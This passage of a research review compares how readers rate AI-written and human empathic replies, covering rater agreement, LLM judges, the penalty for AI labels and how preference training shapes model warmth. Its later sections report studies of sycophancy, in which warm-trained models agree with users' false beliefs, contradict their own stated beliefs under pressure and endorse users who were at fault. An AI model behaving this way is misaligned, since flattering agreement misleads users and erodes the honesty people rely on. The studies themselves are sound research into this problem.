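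The researchers also had LLMs edit the physicians' replies to make them more empathic. In a few cases, the original was still rated higher. Some of these originals were unusually detailed and personal, and in others the LLM had removed a reference to earlier contact with the patient. These few cases are consistent with the smaller AI advantage in studies where clinicians answered their own patients.

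A conversation also tests whether the writer can adjust when a first attempt at comfort fails. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes an evaluation of a full live session in which the chatbot managed the basics of therapy but struggled to adapt to the individual. The reframing experiment with live exchanges shows that GPT-4 can keep its lead outside prepared scenarios, but reframing one situation is much easier than conducting a therapy session. Researchers have done far less to answer this objection than to answer those about effort and length.

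### Whether people agree about what is empathic

All these comparisons assume that people can recognise empathy in a text. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts in communication, a group of crowdworkers and three LLMs answered the same questions about each conversation. The questions, 21 in total, came from four rating schemes.

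The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a pair of ratings of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as a pair of 1 and 2. The results below use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the LLM.

| Who was compared | Median κ across the 21 questions |
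|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.58 |
| Experts with the LLM | 0.60 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the published values for the 21 questions have a median of 0.33.

Even experts agreed only moderately, and they agreed most on things they could point to in the text. Their median agreement was 0.69 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers was only 0.15 on the question most like those in the AI comparisons, which asked whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings.

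One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts. Of the other three, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged elaboration and one thought it demonstrated understanding.

Such disagreement doesn't by itself create a lead for AI. If raters differ at random, the noise increases the standard deviation and makes a real difference look smaller:

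observed d = true d × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies themselves. With a reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 0.80 would appear as 0.57. By this reasoning, poor agreement may have led researchers to underestimate AI's advantage.

A mistake that most raters share is more serious, because adding raters doesn't remove it. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging several crowdworkers' answers did not raise their agreement to the experts' level. If laypeople tend to mistake polite, fluent writing for understanding, a very large sample would only estimate that mistaken impression more precisely.

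Experts may not have the right standard either. For one set of conversations, the people who received the support also rated it. On six questions, their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their scores to be polite. But if the aim is to find out whether people feel understood, it makes little sense to overrule the recipients because an expert found the reply weak.

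### AI judges of AI text

LLMs are cheap to use as judges, and in the study by Kumar and colleagues they agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the researchers list the supporters in all four sets of conversations as people, and an LLM can rank human replies well and still be biased when comparing them with AI replies.

Luo and colleagues had four models write replies to the prostate patients. Two LLM judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3, then decided whether the physician's reply or the AI's was more empathic, or whether they were equal. The judges preferred the AI's reply in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the judge. When the models instead edited the physicians' replies, with instructions to keep them roughly the same length, the judges preferred the edited version in more than 90% of cases.

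To check the judges, the researchers asked three men who had undergone the same surgery to compare physicians' replies with Gemini's. The judges' "alignment" with the men was 0.57 for Qwen3 and 0.55 for Llama 3. The paper doesn't define this score. If it is the share of matching verdicts, the men preferred Gemini's replies much less often than the judges did. Qwen3 chose Gemini's reply in about 97% of cases, so 57% agreement would mean the men preferred it in at most about 60%.

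The judges showed no clear favouritism towards their own model families, since each preferred Gemini's replies to the physicians' at least as often as it preferred those of its own family's model. Both may still favour AI-style writing. A model that has learned to express empathy with certain phrases may rate replies higher for using them. But the physicians' replies averaged only 66 words, so many may really have been curt, and the near-unanimous verdicts fit either explanation. The two judges agreed much less when both texts came from AI. For Mistral's replies, Qwen3 preferred the edited version to the one written from scratch by 54% to 7%, while Llama 3 preferred the from-scratch version by 75% to 25%.

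LLMs also use rating scales differently from people. In *Talk, Listen, Connect*, Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2025) asked people and GPT-4o how much empathy they felt for the tellers of personal stories. GPT-4o's scores were higher on average (3.62 against 3.23 out of 5), varied less, and correlated only weakly with people's (r = 0.25). The study doesn't show that GPT-4o would misjudge replies, because it asked about the rater's own reaction to a story rather than the quality of a reply. But it is a reason to test an LLM on the exact task before using it as a judge. For comparisons of AI and human text, that means including many pairs in which people preferred the human reply and checking how often the LLM does too.

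### A fairer comparison

AI replies have kept their lead when the human writers were stronger, when the replies were equal in average length, and when recipients did the rating, though researchers have mostly tested these conditions one at a time. The size of the lead depends heavily on who writes the human replies. Using the same rating method, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 0.68 points between GPT-4 (4.09) and the human replies (3.41), and Gueorguieva and colleagues later found a gap of 0.47 between GPT-4 Turbo (4.18) and psychology graduates (3.71).

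A single experiment could test most of the sceptics' objections. Patients at a clinic would agree in advance that either a person or an AI might answer their messages. Researchers would then randomly assign each patient to one of three writers: their own clinician working as usual, their own clinician with an extra ten minutes of paid time per message, or an AI with access to the same records. Half of the writers in each group would keep to a word limit. Another clinician would check every reply for safety. Each exchange would continue for several messages.

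Patients would rate the first reply and the whole exchange on a validated scale with several questions, without knowing who had written to them. Onlookers and trained experts would rate the same messages. Comparing the two groups of clinicians would show how much time matters, and comparing replies with and without the word limit would show how much length matters. The difference between ratings of the first reply and the whole exchange would show whether AI's lead lasts beyond the first reply. A similar trial by telephone could test spoken replies.

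Such an experiment would need many clinicians as well as many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, each group needs about 16 / d² patients, which is 100 for d = 0.4 and 400 for d = 0.2. But patients with the same clinician tend to give similar ratings, so the researchers would have to multiply these numbers by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their ratings. With 20 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 1,160 patients and 58 clinicians in each group. The comparisons with crisis responders, couple therapists and freelancers each used fewer than 30 human writers.

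If AI's lead disappeared when clinicians had ten more minutes, the earlier ratings would mostly have reflected doctors' lack of time. If AI still led those clinicians when replies were the same length and conversations ran to several messages, sceptics would have to explain its lead some other way.

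## The view that empathy depends on who sends the message

Even a fair blind comparison hides the sender from the reader. Some psychologists and philosophers think this removes most of what makes empathy valuable. In their view, kind words matter because someone chose to give you time and attention and may do so again, and good wording can't supply that.

### Why effort makes a message informative

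The psychologist Anat Perry sets out one version of this argument in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). When someone responds to your bad news with real empathy, their message comforts you and also leads you to expect more closeness and commitment from them in future. Perry proposes that empathy no longer helps you predict how the relationship will go when it becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced".

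Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why cost matters. Suppose you can't tell whether a colleague cares about you, and after your father's funeral the colleague sends a long, thoughtful letter. Then

odds of caring after the letter = odds before × P(letter if they care) / P(letter if they don't).

Suppose 60% of colleagues who care would write such a letter, but only 10% of those who don't, because it takes an hour. If the odds that a colleague cares were even beforehand, receiving a letter raises them to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. Now suppose an LLM can write the letter in a minute, and 80% of the caring colleagues and 50% of the indifferent ones send one. Receiving a letter then raises the odds to only 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. The letter may be better written, but it is much weaker evidence that the colleague cares.

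A chatbot that writes to you on its own behalf is the extreme case. It would offer the same sympathy to anyone who typed the same words, so the ratio is 1. You can rely on it to answer tomorrow, as everyone else can, but its sympathy gives you no reason to think you matter to it in particular.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that people reason this way. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 399 people judged the senders of messages in imagined scenarios. When a message was labelled as written with AI help, people treated it as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, as a ratio closer to 1 would imply, but they didn't necessarily think worse of the sender. By the same logic, the label should reduce both the credit for a warm message and the blame for a cold one.

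Perry has also run experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and into answering it (*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, 2026). The more human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they reported.

### The same reply under two labels

If empathy depends on who sends the message, people should value the same reply less when they think an AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply labelled as written by either a human or an AI. An LLM wrote every reply. Those who thought a human had written theirs found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and different models.

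In the first study, participants were told that their partner was an AI or another participant, then waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, according to Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. This means that a randomly chosen reader who was told the partner was human would give a higher rating than one who was told it was an AI about 60% of the time. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.43, for "positivity resonance", which combines mutual warmth, feeling uplifted together, and trust and respect.

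Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. In later experiments, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the feeling and caring replies higher when they thought a person had written them. This is sensible, because a machine without feelings can still describe your situation correctly, but it can't truthfully say "my heart aches for you".

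Zhao repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed data from 272 participants. The human label again raised empathy ratings, by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.7). The gap was clear for shared feeling and care but not statistically significant for understanding. The penalty for AI therefore persisted with the newer model, though the interval is too wide to show whether it had grown.

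An LLM wrote every reply in these studies, so they can't show whether the penalty outweighs AI's better wording. *AI can help people feel heard* also varied the actual writer, using replies from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or a person. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that the two effects roughly cancelled, and correctly labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

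Whether AI replies still get higher ratings once people know who wrote them seems to depend on which humans the AI is compared with. USC Marshall, the business school where the study's three researchers work, describes the human writers as untrained, yet accurate labels were enough to bring their ratings level with the AI's. With accurate labels, the chatbot answering medical questions kept most of its lead over hurried physicians, and GPT-4 kept some of its lead over crisis responders.

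Disclosure reversed the result in a study of therapy transcripts described in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. Once the researchers revealed which transcripts were real, participants rated the human ones above the AI ones for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. Learning a transcript's source doesn't change the facts in it, so participants evidently revised their whole opinion of it. The same participants rated the transcripts before and after the reveal, so some may have felt that they ought to side with the therapists.

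### Choosing a person anyway

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would receive which reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between human and AI replies. On each turn of the first three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They wrote three words describing how they felt and picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The reply actually came from the source they picked.

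In the fourth experiment, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. The researchers sent each participant two replies within about a day, one to a situation where they had chosen a human and one to a situation where they had chosen AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
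|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 adults | One online recruit per participant | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The empathy figure for the first experiment averages six ratings, including how comforted people felt. In each experiment, people chose the human more often but gave the AI's replies higher ratings, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox".

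The preference is consistent but mild. Picking a card had no downside, and with 16 or 20 turns, many people probably tried both decks out of curiosity. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that a subset of people do want AI empathy. The second experiment shows no sign of such a group. If every student had picked the human deck with a probability of 57.8% on each of the 20 turns, about 18% would have chosen AI more often than not by chance, and the actual figure was 16%. In the first experiment, the same calculation gives 19%, but 25% mostly chose AI, so a few people there may have really preferred it.

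The ratings are also biased, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. Anyone who chose the AI deck only for situations that seemed to suit it gave the AI an easier test. The AI's large lead in the first two experiments was also partly due to the human writers, five research assistants who each had to write 40 replies. With better human replies, the lead shrank to about a fifth of a point.

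Some people will even wait for a human reply. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper by Rubin and colleagues, describes two studies that offered a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Some participants said they would wait up to two years. An online experiment can't test a wait that long, so the longest stated waits are better evidence of what people think is right than of what they would do when upset. Those who chose to wait expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports, while those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

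These choices fit Perry's theory poorly in one respect. The human was a stranger whom participants had no prospect of meeting, so the reply couldn't tell them much about future closeness. People may be applying a habit that serves them well with friends. But in one of the waiting studies, some participants chose to wait even though the person would only read about their experience and never respond, and so would send no signal at all. These participants seem to have valued another mind knowing what had happened to them, which is a different reason for caring about the sender.

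The preference may not be specific to empathy. Wenger and colleagues note that people also avoid AI advice on dating, moral dilemmas and social issues, and that a general dislike of algorithms could explain their results.

Perry's argument also depends on people knowing that empathy is hard work for humans and no work for a machine, but participants in all four experiments rated the AI's replies as more effortful. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how thorough the reply looked. Either way, a polished reply can seem to have taken effort when it didn't.

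Perceived effort was more strongly linked to empathy ratings when the reply came from a person. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. The third experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. Human replies that seem to have taken the most effort therefore come close to the AI's in empathy, but most people don't write that way to strangers. These figures don't prove that effort causes the higher ratings, since readers who like a reply may assume that its author tried hard.

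### Experiments in which the label mattered less

The main evidence against a strong label effect comes from Festor and colleagues, who concluded that ratings of their breakup advice depended mostly on the text. In their first experiment, with 641 people, no effect of the label passed the threshold they had set, P < 0.01. Participants rated the AI's text higher than the human text for understanding and motivation to help, whichever label it carried.

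However, the results of the two experiments fit a small penalty for the AI label better than no penalty. In the first experiment, the mean score was lower under the AI label in all eight comparisons (four questions about each of two kinds of text), by an average of 0.14 points. In the second, which had 500 people and more prominent labels, the two significant penalties were small, at d = 0.26 for overall quality and 0.21 for emotional empathy. The penalties for cognitive empathy (P = 0.04) and motivational empathy (P = 0.012) would also have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

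The disagreement with other research is therefore fairly narrow. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, almost the same as in the second breakup experiment. Participants in both studies judged advice as readers. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues and by Zhao, participants had just confided something of their own, and the penalties were 0.34 and 0.47.

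It would make sense for recipients to care more than onlookers about who sent a reply, since only recipients can learn from it who will stand by them. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had no particular need for empathy and that people in acute need, such as patients in palliative care, might be more reluctant to accept it from a machine. But the four studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether recipients do care more. An experiment that gave the same labelled replies to recipients and onlookers would settle it fairly cheaply.

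The choice of texts could also have weakened the effect of the "AI" label, because the texts themselves seemed human. The researchers took AI advice that GPT-4 had written under instructions to sound human, then kept the 50 pieces that earlier readers had found most human.

They also suggest that people have grown used to friendly AI and stopped marking it down. The timing counts against this. They had finished collecting data by the time the scale that Rubin and colleagues used was published, and Zhao later set out to replicate the published paper and still found a penalty. Zhao's participants were older, with a median age of 46.5 compared with an average of 28.4 in the original study, so familiarity may still matter among younger people.

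Emotional empathy was the one quality on which the AI's advice had no advantage in either experiment. Festor and colleagues take this as support for the idea that machines are limited in principle in emotional empathy because they can't feel what the other person feels. But the AI's text scored no higher on this question even when readers believed a person had written it, so the readers' knowledge that it came from a machine can't be the reason. A more likely reason is the wording of the question, which asked whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or been in similar situations. People often mention their own breakups when they give advice, and LLMs seldom write as if they had been through one.

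### Whether it is empathy at all

The experiments concern what people value. In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett defend a separate claim, that AI empathy is fake empathy. No experiment with labels could confirm or refute that claim, because it would show only how readers feel about AI messages. If everyone stopped caring whether a machine had written their condolences, the machine would feel no more than it does now.

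The usual argument is that empathy requires all three of its parts. An LLM has no emotions to share and no wish to help, so whatever it produces can't be empathy, however well it reads. The conclusion follows if this definition of empathy is right, but psychologists dispute the definition. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Davis and co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. The claims that AI is more empathic than doctors and that AI can't be empathic can both be true if the first means that its messages show more understanding and the second means that it feels nothing.

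Inzlicht and colleagues focus on how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel. In their view, a reply that leaves someone comforted and less alone may improve that person's welfare, whether or not the source has an inner life. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* likens empathic AI to a placebo, which helps separate whether a reply comforts someone from whether its source feels anything. A sugar pill can ease pain without containing a drug, and the relief is real even though sugar is not a painkiller. But a doctor who hands out the pills under a false name still has to justify the deception.

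Effort can be good evidence that someone cares, particularly when we don't know them well, but it isn't the same as caring. A nurse who after thirty years finds the right words at once is no less empathic than a trainee who struggles for them. Expressing empathy takes an LLM no effort, which is a reason not to infer from its kind words whether it cares. Whether it does depends on what goes on inside it, and the argument rests on the widely shared assumption that LLMs have no feelings.

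### Messages written with AI help

Because of the label penalty, people who disclose that they used AI to write a message risk having the reader discount it, but if they don't disclose it, the reader credits them with attention they may not have given.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelling advice as the joint work of a human and AI reduced perceived empathy and reliability about as much as labelling it as AI alone. So readers give a doctor who carefully checks and rewrites an AI draft about as much credit as they would give a chatbot. The label didn't explain what each had contributed, and readers might give higher ratings if told "your doctor wrote this and used AI to make it clearer". *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response* gives little reason to expect this, though, because ratings of empathy and support fell when people believed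 AI was involved at all.

In the medical experiment that varied both writer and label, the chatbot's wording raised empathy ratings far more than the AI label lowered them. Hospitals therefore seem able to tell patients when AI drafted a reply, since those patients should on average still find it warmer than a rushed note from a physician.

A friend has more to lose by using AI, because people value a friend's letter largely for what it reveals about the friend, and better prose can't make up for losing that. A friend who hides the AI's part keeps the credit only while nobody suspects it. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, suspicions of AI help were associated with lower ratings. Zhao found a tendency in the same direction in a much smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant, and Zhao wonders whether people are becoming more tolerant of such help.

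If suspicion does lower ratings, some of the harm from hidden AI use falls on people who don't use it. In the funeral letter example, the ratio drops from 6 to 1.6 for every letter, including one that a colleague spent an hour writing by hand, because the recipient can't tell whether AI wrote it. Each person who sends an undisclosed AI letter gains a little and makes everyone else's letters slightly less convincing. Reliable disclosure would protect honest writers, but those who gain most from hiding their AI use are the least likely to disclose it.

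Writers can still show attention in ways that are harder to hand over to AI, such as telephoning, visiting, or mentioning something that only they would remember about the person who died. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that someone too tired to face another condolence message might use AI as a guide, much as participants in the coaching experiment did. Wenger adds in the same interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. The AI label matters much less then, because the person would otherwise receive no reply.

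## The view that models are trained to win approval

The last of the four explanations is that developers train models to win approval. This could help explain why AI text scores so well when nobody knows who sent it, which people's attachment to a human sender can't explain. Developers show raters two replies, ask which is better, and train the model to write more like the winner. Researchers running a blind comparison also show readers two replies and ask much the same question, so if the AI wins, that is partly the result it was trained to produce.

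### How preference training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a base model and trains it on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the company scores them using various reward signals and adjusts the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

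One common signal comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard version. Each reply has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers collect many comparisons and adjust the reward model until its scores best fit the raters' choices. This process doesn't distinguish replies that raters chose because they were correct from replies they chose because they were comforting.

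Suppose that warmth adds 0.5 to a reply's score, while an error subtracts 1, but only for raters who spot it. A warm, wrong reply now competes with a plain, correct one. Raters who spot the error see a gap of −0.5 and choose the warm reply 38% of the time. Those who miss it see a gap of +0.5 and choose it 62% of the time. If 40% of raters spot the error, the warm, wrong reply wins

0.4 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.62 ≈ 0.52,

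or 52% of the time. The plain reply would come out ahead only if more than half of the raters noticed the mistake.

A 52% majority sounds harmless, but training can amplify it. In the usual method, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) summarises, developers train the LLM towards high reward and penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

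new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r / β).

If the warm, wrong reply wins 52% of comparisons, its score is about 0.1 higher than the other reply's. With a β of 0.05, a model that started out equally likely to write either reply would end up writing the warm, wrong one about 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this, and a larger β would weaken the effect, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

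By the same numbers, a reply that is both warm and correct would beat the plain, correct reply 62% of the time and the warm, wrong one 59% of the time. So approval training doesn't reward mistakes in general. The exception is when the truth is unwelcome, because a correction may then be unable to match the warmth of agreeing.

### What raters reward

The example assumes that raters like warmth and sometimes miss errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used these features to predict which reply crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favored more truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance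 of winning by more than about six percentage points.

But a rater who prefers an agreeable reply may be preferring a correct answer, since the user is sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an LLM judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three sets of human choices. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

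| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement only weakly overall, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. The last column is more worrying for emotional support, because Chatbot Arena users preferred agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement in those cases, so what a model learns from approval depends on who rates it.

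Developers also use LLMs to rate replies against written criteria. To test whether kind-sounding criteria could cause problems, Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed some of these values. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

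More preference training does not always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Training models to be warmer

If training makes models warmer, it may change more than their tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from a small Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer. They instructed it to leave every fact unchanged while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend, according to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

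After training each model on the warm replies, the researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added sentences that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
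| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so an extra seven points is a lot. But the increases of 10 to 30 points described in the abstract are larger than the average increase on any of the four tests (4.9 to 8.6 points).

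The researchers ran several checks on whether warmth was really to blame:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a difference of 7.0 points.
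- Three of the models also received cold training, on the same conversations rewritten to be direct and neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- Telling models to be warm in the prompt, with no extra training, also tended to cost accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold training is the most persuasive check because it used the same conversations and method but did not produce the same losses.

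However, the models were trained to imitate warm replies, not through preference training, in which raters choose between replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people tend to avoid contradiction when they are being kind, and that models learn both habits from human writing. If so, training for warmth brings out a link already present in human writing. The researchers also mention that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

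### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the losses come mostly from retraining on ill-suited data. They rebuilt the same kind of dataset at ten times the size and added a version that the earlier experiment lacked, with the original replies unaltered. On the three knowledge tests that both teams used, their models lost an average of 6.3 percentage points after training on the unaltered replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so warmth caused no additional loss on these tests.

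Both teams could be right. Shi and colleagues retrained only models of about 8 billion parameters, whereas the earlier experiment trained only larger models to be cold. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining, and larger ones mainly from training for warmth. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions in two of their three tests, while the earlier experiment let models answer freely, which leaves more room to humour the user.

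Their sycophancy measure could hardly have shown any harm from warmth, because the original Llama model gave the non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time and had almost no room to get worse.

They then tried data that suited the tests better, again in two versions. One was warm throughout. The other matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. With this data, even the uniformly warm models lost no more than three points on any of the three knowledge tests. This is good evidence that a model can become warmer without forgetting much.

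One of the tests, MASK, measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Uniformly warm training lowered honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models, while matching the tone to the task changed them by −8, +20 and −6. So the warm models mostly kept their knowledge but contradicted it more often under pressure. The original warmth experiment found something similar with users who held false beliefs.

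Shi and colleagues also rewarded empathy directly, using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on empathy scores from an LLM judge. The model's rating on a counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for factual recall and honesty each fell by about six points. They ran this only once, on one model, so the losses could partly be chance. The reward also included the judge's impression of accuracy, but nobody checked the replies against correct answers. The worked example has the same weakness.

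### What agreement does to ratings

A reply can be sycophantic by taking the user's side in a quarrel, even if it contains no factual error. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models still endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

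Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much the endorsing reply changed their ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

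| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed them, and these replies also made them less inclined to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Training a model on these quality ratings would therefore teach it to endorse users.

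The first experiment also tested endorsement and criticism in both a warm, human-like tone and a neutral one. Tone had no significant effect on perceived quality, on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. In these disputes, people were evidently responding to whether the reply supported them. A warm tone also did little to make criticism more welcome, so phrasing corrections kindly may not solve the problem.

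The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from pleasure at endorsement and how much from annoyance at criticism. In the first two experiments, the participant was also supposed to be at fault in every dispute. If participants had been in the right, the endorsing reply would have been better advice as well as more popular.

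Cheng and colleagues measured quality and trust but not empathy, which Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. In two studies with nearly 300 people each, participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. They then rated the chatbot's empathy and three aspects of sycophancy.

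| Aspect of sycophancy | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | .34 and .34 | −.01 and .02 |
| Obsequiousness (flattery, eagerness to please) | .09 and −.06 | −.26 and −.34 |
| Excitement about the conversation | .45 and .45 | .24 and .25 |

Readers rated flattering chatbots as no more empathic and less trustworthy. They rated chatbots that never questioned the user as more empathic and no less trustworthy. But a correlation of .34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in empathy ratings, so sycophancy is at most a modest part of what readers perceive as empathy. Most of the blind comparisons also gave little to agree or disagree with, since someone who has found a lump or lost a parent isn't usually asking whether they were in the right.

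### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

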